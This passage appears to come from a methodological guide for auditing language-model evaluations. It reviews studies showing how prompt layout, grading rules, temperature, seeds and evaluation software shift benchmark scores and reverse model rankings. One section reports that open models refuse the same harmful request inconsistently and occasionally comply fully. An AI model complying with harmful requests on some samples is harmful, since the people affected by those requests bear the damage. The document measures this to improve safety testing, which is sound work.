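If the format effects are equal, the last bracket is zero and the choice of format doesn't affect the comparison. But Sclar and colleagues found that when one format did worse than another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did worse on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, and on Falcon-7B 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On LLaMA-2-7B, the median task had a standard deviation of about 4 points across formats. If two models varied independently by that much, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A four-point lead with one format would then be weak evidence of a lead in general.

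Changing the prompt format sometimes reversed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so an evaluator who had used only one of the formats would have had no warning that the other would reverse the ranking.

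### One item in two formats

One of the 53 tasks asks whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Here is an invented passage in two of the formats that Sclar and colleagues tested, without the instructions and solved example that would come first:

```
passage:Accountants never tell jokes.
 answer:
```

```
passage Accountants never tell jokes.
 answer
```

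The only difference is two colons. Besides the usual details of the run, an auditor would save both templates exactly, including spaces and line breaks, and the solved examples in their order. For each item the auditor would then record something like this (the results are also invented):

| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| Written output | "profession" | "Many people think that" |
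| Matches one of the four options? | Yes | No |
| Grade for written output | 1 | 0 |
| Most probable option | gender | profession |
| Grade for most probable option | 0 | 1 |

Both grades are worth recording because they can favor opposite formats over a whole task. When Sclar and colleagues took the most probable option as the answer, accuracy on this task was 4% with colons and 83% without. When they checked how the written output began, it was 61% with colons and 33% without. The 4% is suspicious because random guessing among four options would get about 25%.

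### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A grade of 0 can mean that the model gave a wrong answer or that the grading program could not find an answer. Mehta (2026) measured the two separately in *Format Sensitivity Index*. He tested four models on seven question-answering tasks, with 200 questions per task and five seeds. Each question appeared in five "wrappers", templates that ask for the answer in different forms: plain text, JSON (a strict data-exchange format), labelled fields, labelled fields between special markers, and reasoning followed by an answer. The test produced 140,000 outputs.

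The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst wrapper on a task. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same gap for the share of outputs from which the program could extract an answer. Averaged over the seven tasks, in percentage points, they were:

| Model | FSI (accuracy) | PSI (readable answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
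| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. The prompt prohibited Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but 85% of the outputs began with the Markdown symbols that mark a block of code. The program could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and accuracy was 0.7% with unreadable outputs counted as wrong. Phi-4 was therefore right in about 25% of the readable outputs (0.7 / 2.8). Because there were only about 200 of these out of 7,000, and they may not be typical, we can infer almost nothing about Phi-4's knowledge from the 0.7%.

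Mehta also fitted a regression that controlled for model, task and wrapper. A 10-point rise in the share of readable outputs was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this relationship is built in, because the program marks every unreadable output as wrong. The study also capped outputs at 24 tokens, which probably cut off many answers in the wrapper that asked for reasoning first. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from the cap rather than the layout.

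Whether an unreadable answer should count against a model depends on the claim being audited. If the claim is that Phi-4 knows school science, the auditor should fix the extraction program and grade the outputs again. Unreadable answers should count as failures when the claim is that Phi-4 can supply data to software that accepts only valid JSON, although some companies offer settings that force valid output, and Mehta did not test those settings.

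### Is the sensitivity in the model or the grader?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 templates each. For the multiple-choice tests, they compared the usual scoring by option probabilities with using a judge model to check the written answer against the correct one.

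On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the answers were scored by the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable. The average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

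Even for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2, so improvements in newer models were not the only cause. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions gave equally stable results without a judge model.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a similar fault in their own grading software. When they asked five small models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. The grader gave credit only if the output, or its last line, began with the correct letter. They regraded the same outputs with a program that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and accuracy rose to 76%.

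Rigid grading can produce some of the largest swings, but it doesn't explain all the variation. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Hua and colleagues' judge raised the correlation between rankings of the open-weight models only from 0.15 to 0.50. When they had people grade a sample of answers, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others on 48% of the sampled GPQA questions, and on 27% of the sampled questions across all six tests. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability. That is fair for average scores, because gains and losses on different questions can cancel out, but the results are weaker evidence that a model answers a particular question reliably.

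Karmakar and Chatterjee also found an effect that may come from the models rather than the grading. In two tests of classifying short passages, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five models when the instructions were moved away from the text. The same change had little effect on reasoning questions. They suggest that the change may have made it unclear whether to classify the text or continue it. Rigid grading may account for some of the drop, since Mistral-7B scored 43% on a test with two possible answers, where random guesses would average about 50%. But a more flexible grader would not find a correct answer if a model continued the passage instead of classifying it.

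Larger format changes also produce differences that flexible grading does not remove. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and used three judge models to grade the last two. GLM4-9B answered only 12% of the questions correctly in all four forms. Training it on all four raised this to 20%, which suggests that at least part of the problem was in the model. However, unlike two layouts of the same question, these forms are not equivalent, because a list of options gives the model extra information.

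Judge models also have prompts, and changing the wording or format of those prompts can change the judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed which of two answers it preferred on 2 of 10 questions for one judge and 3 of 10 for another. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the same judge gives systematically different scores when it has to answer with a rating from 1 to 5 instead of true or false. Hua and colleagues' judge had the easier task of comparing an answer with a known correct one, and it agreed closely with people on five of the six tests. An auditor who sees a large format effect should first regrade the saved outputs, because if the effect disappears, the grading caused it.

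### Do newer models still vary?

Most of these results come from small or old models, and stronger ones seem less sensitive to layout. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that switching between plain text, Markdown and the data formats JSON and YAML affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. But Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and stability among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

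In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with six open-weight models. They altered the questions in several ways and recorded the largest drop in score from each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. The change most like those in FormatSpread, adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, lowered scores by 0.8 points for GPT-5, 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21.6 for Llama 3.1-8B. Typos and similar damage to the words lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings.

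A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even the smallest reordering. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so noise probably caused some of these reorderings.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test in three styles: a bare question, detailed instructions to act as an expert, and a demand for only the letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Equivalence tests showed that any differences between styles for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were smaller than 2 points. For the two smallest models, which scored below 64%, Ku found no significant difference but could not show equivalence. Scores near 99% leave little room to vary, so these results are weaker evidence about harder tests.

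Recent models' answers to individual questions can also change while their average score stays steady. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems and on reworded versions of them. GPT-5.1 and two other models scored about the same on both versions, but they solved some problems in only one version. The strongest models in the study were more consistent.

### Averages, ranges and worst cases

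In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues proposed that evaluators test many prompts and summarize the results in a way that suits their purpose. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using well over a hundred paraphrased instructions for most tasks. In 15 of the 25 tasks for which they generated paraphrases automatically, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. They graded many of the tasks by exact text matching, so Hua and colleagues' objection may apply to some of these reversals.

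Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts for developers who want a model that copes with varied instructions. For someone building one application, who can choose the prompt, they recommend comparing models using each one's best prompt. The two measures gave different results on one set of tasks, where models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5, an older Google model, with their best prompts but fell behind on average.

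Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range. Cao and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal Romanou and colleagues describe, favour the worst case as a lower bound on what a model can do. These proposals compete less than they seem to, because each summary suits a different claim:

| Claim | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Best format, chosen on separate items |
| The model works well for people who write their own prompts | Average, weighted by how people actually write |
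| A product with one fixed template works well | Score with that template |
| The score does not depend on the format | Range, with the noise floor |
| Model A is better than model B | Difference with each format, and the number of reversals |
| A safeguard holds however someone words a request | Worst case found, and how hard the auditor searched |

Ranges and worst cases need more care than averages because they become more extreme as more formats are tested, even if format has no effect. If each measured accuracy has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected range is 4.6 points with 10 formats and almost 9 with 320. With five formats and noise of 1 point, it is 2.3 points, about the same as the FSI of 2.4 that Mehta measured for Qwen-2.5-72B. An auditor who reports a range should also give the number of formats and retest the best and worst formats on new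 items.

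## Decoding parameters and seeds: retesting claimed gains in mathematical reasoning

In early 2025 many research groups trained small open-weight models further on mathematics problems and reported higher scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested 23 of these models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Some gains persisted, but others shrank or disappeared.

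The groups had mainly used two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes attempts that reach a right answer more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which here usually came from a larger model. Nine of the retested models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions from its much larger R1.

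The original papers had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and anywhere from 1 to 64 attempts per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues used one software package throughout, tuned the decoding parameters for each model, and ran six tests:

- AIME'24 and AIME'25, two years of an American mathematics contest with 30 questions a year (ten seeds)
- AMC'23, 40 questions from an easier contest (ten seeds)
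- MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which are larger sets of problems (three seeds)

### One answer is worth 3.3 points

On a 30-question test such as AIME'24, three lucky answers raise the score by 10 percentage points. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Distill on this test 64 times without changing any setting. The model averaged 31.2%, but single runs ranged from 20.0% (6 correct answers) to 43.3% (13 correct).

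The standard deviation of those 64 scores is 5.9 points. If you pick two of the runs at random, the second scores at least 10 points higher than the first about one time in six. A research group could therefore easily report a 10-point improvement without having changed the model.

For a fixed set of $n$ questions, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)},$$

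where $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$. Questions that the model always or never solves add nothing to the sum. If R1-Distill had a 31% chance on every question, the standard deviation would be 8.5 points. The actual figure is lower because some questions are much easier for it than others.

Averaging $K$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$. With noise of this size and one run per model, a lead must be about 16 points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to about 5 points with ten runs each and about 2 with 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests, which is enough to expose a false gain of 15 points but not to confirm a true gain of 3. Regardless of the number of runs, the result applies only to those 30 questions.

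### How far the settings moved the scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the settings on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. These are the largest effects they reported:

| What changed | Variation in points |
|---|---|
| Seed, over 20 single runs | up to 15 on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 |
| Computing cluster, five in all | up to 8 on AIME'24 |

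In the temperature, top-p and hardware comparisons, each score on the small tests was an average over several seeds, normally ten, which reduces noise but does not remove it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of five ten-run averages, and about 6 points with 11 averages. The 15-point temperature effect is much larger than either gap. The top-p effect may be smaller than the table suggests, although accuracy generally rose with top-p, which noise would not explain.

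Higher temperatures tended to give higher accuracy but less stable scores, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using each model's best temperature and top-p. As with prompts, an auditor should choose these settings on questions separate from those used for the final score, because picking the highest of 11 averages, each from ten runs, would overstate a model's score by about 3 points through luck alone.

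Accuracy also fell with low output limits or without a model's chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Switching between two evaluation packages made no difference to R1-Distill but changed another model's score on AIME'24, that of S1.1-7B, from 22.2% to 17.7%. Both of S1.1-7B's scores are averages of only three runs, so the difference could be noise.

### Claimed and remeasured gains

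In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained three versions of R1-Distill for about $42. One, Open-RS3, scored 46.7% on AIME'24, above the 44.6% they list for OpenAI's o1-preview. Their paper also lists published scores for R1-Distill and two rival versions, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR. The table compares each version's published lead over R1-Distill with the lead in the retest.

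| Model | AIME'24, published | AIME'24, retested | AMC'23, published | AMC'23, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +7.1 | +3.5 |
| Open-RS2 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +17.1 | +1.5 |
| Open-RS3 | +17.9 | +1.0 | +9.6 | −2.3 |
| STILL-3 | +3.7 | +6.0 | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +14.3 | +8.3 | +10.7 | +4.7 |

On retesting, Open-RS2's gain over R1-Distill on AMC'23 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 1.5. Open-RS2's score fell from 80.0% to 73.0%, while R1-Distill's rose from 62.9% to 71.5%. A baseline score that is too low can exaggerate a gain as much as a lucky score for the new model.

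Dang and Ngo's scores for their own models on these two contests all match whole numbers of correct answers, as single runs would produce (46.7% is 14 out of 30). They also tracked AMC'23 scores during training, and the versions they chose as Open-RS1 and Open-RS2 have the same scores as the peaks they describe. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. But luck with the seed may not explain all of Open-RS3's result, since none of Sun and colleagues' 64 runs of R1-Distill reached 46.7%.

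Of the nine models built on R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. STILL-3 came closer to a robust gain than their verdict of "no significant improvement" suggests. Its retested gain on AIME'24 was larger than the published one and about 2.6 standard errors above zero. However, it gained only 1.7 points on AIME'25, and with nine models and six tests, one result like the AIME'24 gain could easily occur by chance.

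In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reported a similar problem with baselines. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including some that reported gains from a single training example or from random rewards. In most of them, the size of the improvement was unclear because the papers' scores for the original models were well below the official ones. Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

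### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned from R1's solutions. For example, the Oat-Zero method raised the MATH500 score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%. Only one model trained with reinforcement learning, Open Reasoner Zero, clearly beat its instruction-tuned counterpart, on five of the six tests.

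Some gains also did not carry over to the next year's contest. LIMR, another version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting, meaning training improved scores on a familiar test more than it improved general ability. AIME'25 is also harder, which could make gains smaller, but fine-tuned models improved on both contests. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce OpenThinker raised its score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25.

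Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is more mature than reinforcement learning. Their results support this for the models they tested, but they did not compare the two methods under controlled conditions. The fine-tuned models learned from a much stronger model's solutions, and R1-Distill had already had that kind of training before reinforcement learning.

Later work casts doubt on gains from both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave original and further-trained models the same short round of training on the test task before comparing them. On reasoning tasks, the gap between them largely disappeared for both training methods. Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains came from familiarity with the type of task rather than better reasoning.

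### Changing one condition at a time

Sun and colleagues kept to the official decoding parameters and examined conditions that evaluators more often overlook. They tested DeepSeek's R1-Distill models in four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each result over 64 attempts per question and compared it with a control run. They repeated the control run unchanged to estimate the noise floor, and its scores moved by 0.0 to 1.4 points.

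| What changed | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Order of options or position of the right answer (GPQA Diamond) | mostly above 5 |
| Version of the AIME questions, which differ in how they describe diagrams | up to 3.9 |
| Instruction before or after the question | below 2 |
| Splitting the model across two processors instead of one | below 2 |

A single repeat gives only a rough estimate of the noise. The spread of R1-Distill's individual runs suggests that two 64-run averages on AIME'24 will sometimes differ by 2 points by chance, so the two smallest effects may be noise.

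The largest effect was on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the GPQA science test. Some open-source packages always put the right answer in position A, as Sun and colleagues did in their control run. All four models beat DeepSeek's official scores in that run, by 2.2 to 6.5 points, and they generally scored lower when the right answer was elsewhere. An auditor should randomise the right answer's position so that a bias towards the first option isn't counted as knowledge of science.

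Sun and colleagues also report large effects from fixing the seed, but these are mostly ordinary run-to-run noise. When they asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model each question 16 times with the same seed, the score stopped changing after one or two attempts. The 16 attempts therefore gave little more information than one, while the control run averaged 64 different attempts.

### Results from 2026

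Several newer models are much less sensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 factual questions at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of completely correct answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), two Gemma 4 models were also insensitive to temperature on engineering tasks. The other models did worse as temperature rose when they answered without reasoning, but GPT-OSS-20B did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first.

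Not every recent model is this stable. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 small open-weight models on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. The six more often ran to the token limit or never gave an answer, but they did not state more wrong answers. They included Qwen3.5-9B but not Gemma-4-E4B, the two models from 2026. Most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0, so an auditor who includes 1.3 is testing a setting few users will encounter.

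Scores on small tests vary between seeds even for better models. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 71.7%, 67.9% and 70.8% on AIME'24 with three different seeds, even though each score was an average of eight attempts per question. Enough repetition can still confirm a real gain. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 attempts per question, which reduced the standard deviation between seeds to about 1 point, and its training method gained about 12 points on AIME'24. *TGRL* (2026) tested a new reinforcement learning method on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and over five seeds it beat an existing method by 3.0 to 6.9 points on the AIME tests.

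These seeds affect only the test, but training involves random choices too. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) trained the same small model five times with different seeds. The gains on AIME'24 and AMC'23 were no larger than the variation between training runs, while those on MATH500 and five other tests were consistently positive. An auditor who has only the finished model can't measure this variation, so a rerun can confirm that a particular model improved, but not that the training method reliably works.

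*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation for these agents either.

### Does a model refuse the same request every time?

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) examines how repeatable those results are. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model graded each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

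Across the 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one grade, depending on the model. The table shows how often this happened across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

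Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average across the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests involving copyrighted material were by far the least consistent, and those involving self-harm were the most. At temperature zero, at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes came from the judge giving different grades to identical responses. Larsen did not test larger models or closed ones, so the rates may not apply to them.

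For Llama, a single run matched the majority grade of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero and at least three at higher temperatures. That is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but not enough for a claim about rare failures, because a model that complies once in 20 attempts still has a majority grade of "refusal". In Larsen's data, the model fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request.

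A greedy run is especially bad at finding rare failures. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time at temperature 1, and the most probable token at every step leads to a refusal, greedy decoding will produce a refusal on every run, apart from small computing differences. But if users send that request 10,000 times at temperature 1, the model will comply about 200 times. Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that complies 60% of the time at temperature 1 may comply on every greedy run.

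To support a claim about rare failures, the auditor has to sample many times at the settings people use. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 300 if the rate is 1%.

### When the interface hides the settings

With many closed models, auditors can't choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, OpenAI's API returns an error if a request sets the temperature of a reasoning model. DeepSeek's API accepts the setting for its reasoning model but ignores it, so an auditor could report a "temperature zero" result that was produced at the default temperature.

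This also complicates comparisons between models. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models at temperature zero but had to leave GPT-5.4 at its default. *GIM* (2026) used the default for every model and asked each question five times. Using defaults is fairer if the claim is about the products as customers receive them, though the defaults may differ between models.

An auditor can check whether a temperature setting works by sending the same requests many times at a low value and a high one. If the answers vary just as much at both, the interface is probably ignoring the setting. Variation at temperature zero alone doesn't prove that the setting is being ignored. When Larsen ran Qwen 2.5 on his own software at temperature zero, only 17.6% of requests got identical responses across all five seeds.

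If a model's temperature setting doesn't work, the auditor can repeat the test at the default and limit the conclusion to the service as it ran on those dates. When comparing models, it also helps to run the adjustable ones at several temperatures to see whether the ranking changes. If the developer's own score came from settings that customers can't select, the auditor needs the developer to make those settings available or rerun the test. Otherwise, a difference between the developer's score and the auditor's could come from the settings, the model or chance.

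## Safety rankings of three open models that reverse with the settings

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) counted how often models' ranking on a safety test reverses when an evaluator changes only the settings. They compared three open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B.

### Five tests, 612 scores

The models took five tests:

- TruthfulQA: questions that people often answer with a popular misconception
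- BBQ: questions about people, written to reveal social bias
- ToxiGen: statements about minority groups, to classify as hateful or not
- XSTest: harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with dangerous ones, to detect needless refusals
- CrowS-Pairs: pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other

Li and colleagues varied four settings:

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | bare question; question to "a careful and honest assistant"; detailed multiple-choice instructions; request to reason step by step |
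| Decoding | greedy; temperature 0.3; temperature 0.7 (the last two with a top-p of 0.9) |
| Solved examples | 0, 3 or 5 |
| Scoring rule | label extracted from the written answer; most probable option |

Probability scoring involves no sampling, so they combined it only with greedy decoding. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations with written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 with probability scoring, or 48 in all. CrowS-Pairs works only with probability scoring, so it has only those 12. With three models, the total is 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores.

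Every configuration of a test used the same items (292 for BBQ and 295 for each of the other tests), so the choice of questions can't explain a difference between two configurations. The scores at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 are averages over five seeds.

### The reversal rate

For two models A and B, let $N_+$ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which B does, and $|C|$ the total number of configurations. The reversal rate is

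$$\frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}.$$

This rate is the share of configurations won by the model that wins less often. Ties count for neither model. On TruthfulQA, the least stable pair of models had a rate of 0.479, meaning one model led in 23 of the 48 configurations and the other in at most 25. If there were no ties, two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would name different winners 51% of the time.

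The rate cannot exceed 0.5, because the smaller of two counts is at most half the total. A rate of 0.479 is therefore almost an even split. A small set of configurations can easily reach this maximum. With four, for example, the rate is 0.5 if each model wins two.

A rate of zero means no two configurations in the set have opposite winners. It doesn't rule out ties, and the leading model may be ahead by only one question. Other settings or questions could still reverse the order.

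This table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each test, and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared.

| Test | Highest reversal rate | Orders that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (23 of 48) | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 (21 of 48) | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 (14 of 48) | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3 of 12) | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. That doesn't make the models equal. In every pair, one model led or tied in at least 34 of the 48 configurations, and the average scores were 85.1% for Mistral, 80.3% for Qwen and 76.1% for Yi. So Mistral's general lead on XSTest has some support, but a ranking from a single configuration could easily be one of the unusual ones. (When they counted orders, Li and colleagues broke ties alphabetically, so some of the orders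 may include a tie.)

### Reversals from switching the scoring rule

A sceptic could object that the two scoring rules measure different things. If the ranking changes only when the rule changes, the result may be weak evidence about the effects of prompts or decoding.

On TruthfulQA this objection has some force. Li and colleagues ran four configurations, all with greedy decoding and no solved examples, on three random subsets of the questions. Each configuration gave the same order on all three subsets, apart from one tie:

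| Template | Scoring rule | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Written answer | Yi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Detailed instructions | Written answer | Qwen, Yi (tied on one subset), Mistral |
| Bare question | Probability | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |
| Detailed instructions | Probability | Mistral, Qwen, Yi |

With the bare question and written answers, Yi led Mistral by at least 15 points on every subset. With probability scoring, Yi came last.

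The next table repeats the highest reversal rate for each scoring rule separately, with the number of orders in brackets.

| Test | Written answers only | Probability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 36.1% (4) | 0% (1) | 47.9% (5) |
| BBQ | 25.0% (3) | 8.3% (2) | 43.8% (4) |
| ToxiGen | 36.1% (5) | 41.7% (3) | 35.4% (5) |
| XSTest | 36.1% (6) | 16.7% (3) | 29.2% (6) |

All 12 probability configurations on TruthfulQA gave the same order. The published rates are consistent with one model leading in those 12 and in 13 of the 36 written-answer configurations, so that it leads in 25 of 48 overall and trails in 23. The less common order would then appear in 36.1% of the written-answer configurations and 47.9% of the full set, so part of the headline figure would come from switching between written-answer and probability scoring.

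BBQ shows a larger effect of the same kind. On ToxiGen and XSTest, however, the rates for written answers alone are at least as high as for both rules together, and all six possible orders of the three models appear on XSTest with written answers alone. The two rules are not perfectly matched, because only the written answers include runs at temperatures above zero.

For a claim about a chatbot whose answers people read, written answers are usually more relevant than probability scores, so an auditor could reasonably drop the probability scores. The rankings would still reverse on all four tests that allow written answers. Even so, changing only the scoring rule moved Qwen's score on TruthfulQA by up to 46.8 points.

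### Removing the doubtful configurations

Li and colleagues fixed their configuration set in a recorded version of the code before they looked at reversals. They marked two choices as less standard: the template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and temperature 0.7. Without these, 27 configurations remain for most tests, and the highest reversal rates are:

- TruthfulQA and BBQ: 40.7% (11 of 27)
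- ToxiGen: 44.4% (12 of 27)
- XSTest: 33.3% (9 of 27)
- CrowS-Pairs: 0% (of 9)

Five of the six orders remain on XSTest, and the sixth appears only with temperature 0.7. The unusual settings therefore explain the reversals on CrowS-Pairs but not those on the other tests. The remaining settings are not all standard either, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that no package uses temperature 0.3 by default.

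They also tried a much narrower set of configurations: two templates, greedy decoding, no solved examples and both scoring rules. On each of the four larger tests, there was at least one pair of models in which each model ranked higher in two of the four configurations. This confirms that ordinary settings can reverse a ranking, but four configurations are too few to measure how common reversals are, since the rate can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

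Unreadable answers could also have caused the reversals. With the step-by-step template, the grading program could read an average of 88% of the answers on ToxiGen and 91% on XSTest, but only 48% and 60% in the worst cases. Li and colleagues removed every configuration in which the program could read less than 95% of any model's answers. The highest rates barely changed, and all six possible rankings of the three models still occurred on XSTest.

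That check may have missed some faulty configurations. On both ToxiGen and XSTest, all three models had the same lowest score, 50.5% (149 of 295 items). A model could get about that score by giving the same verdict on every item, and a program could still read those verdicts. Scores from some configurations are probably poor measures of the models' abilities.

A bigger weakness is that the reversal rate ignores the size of a lead. A lead of one question in 295, or 0.3 points, counts as much as a lead of 30 points. On BBQ, the three models' average scores were only 3.3 points apart, which is about one standard error for the difference between two such scores. Small changes could easily reorder models that close together, so a high rate may mean the models are about equally good on the test. The FormatSpread paper handled this better by counting a reversal only when both leads were at least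 2 points. An auditor could go further and count only leads that exceed the noise floor.

Li and colleagues' own software also affected the scores. They reran the whole grid after a code review found eight bugs, the worst of which cut the question off the end of long prompts. The corrections changed individual scores by up to 51 points. The new version cuts long prompts from the beginning instead, so some prompts meant to have five solved examples may contain fewer. Their paper *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes more faults of this kind, including a program that could read only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA.

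### One model in three packages

Li and colleagues also ran an uncompressed copy of Qwen-2.5-7B in three widely used evaluation packages. They requested greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 questions and the same seed in all three.

| Test | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

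Each package drew its own 300 questions, so the samples probably differed. But chance differences between two samples of that size have a standard error of about 4 points, far too small to explain the gaps.
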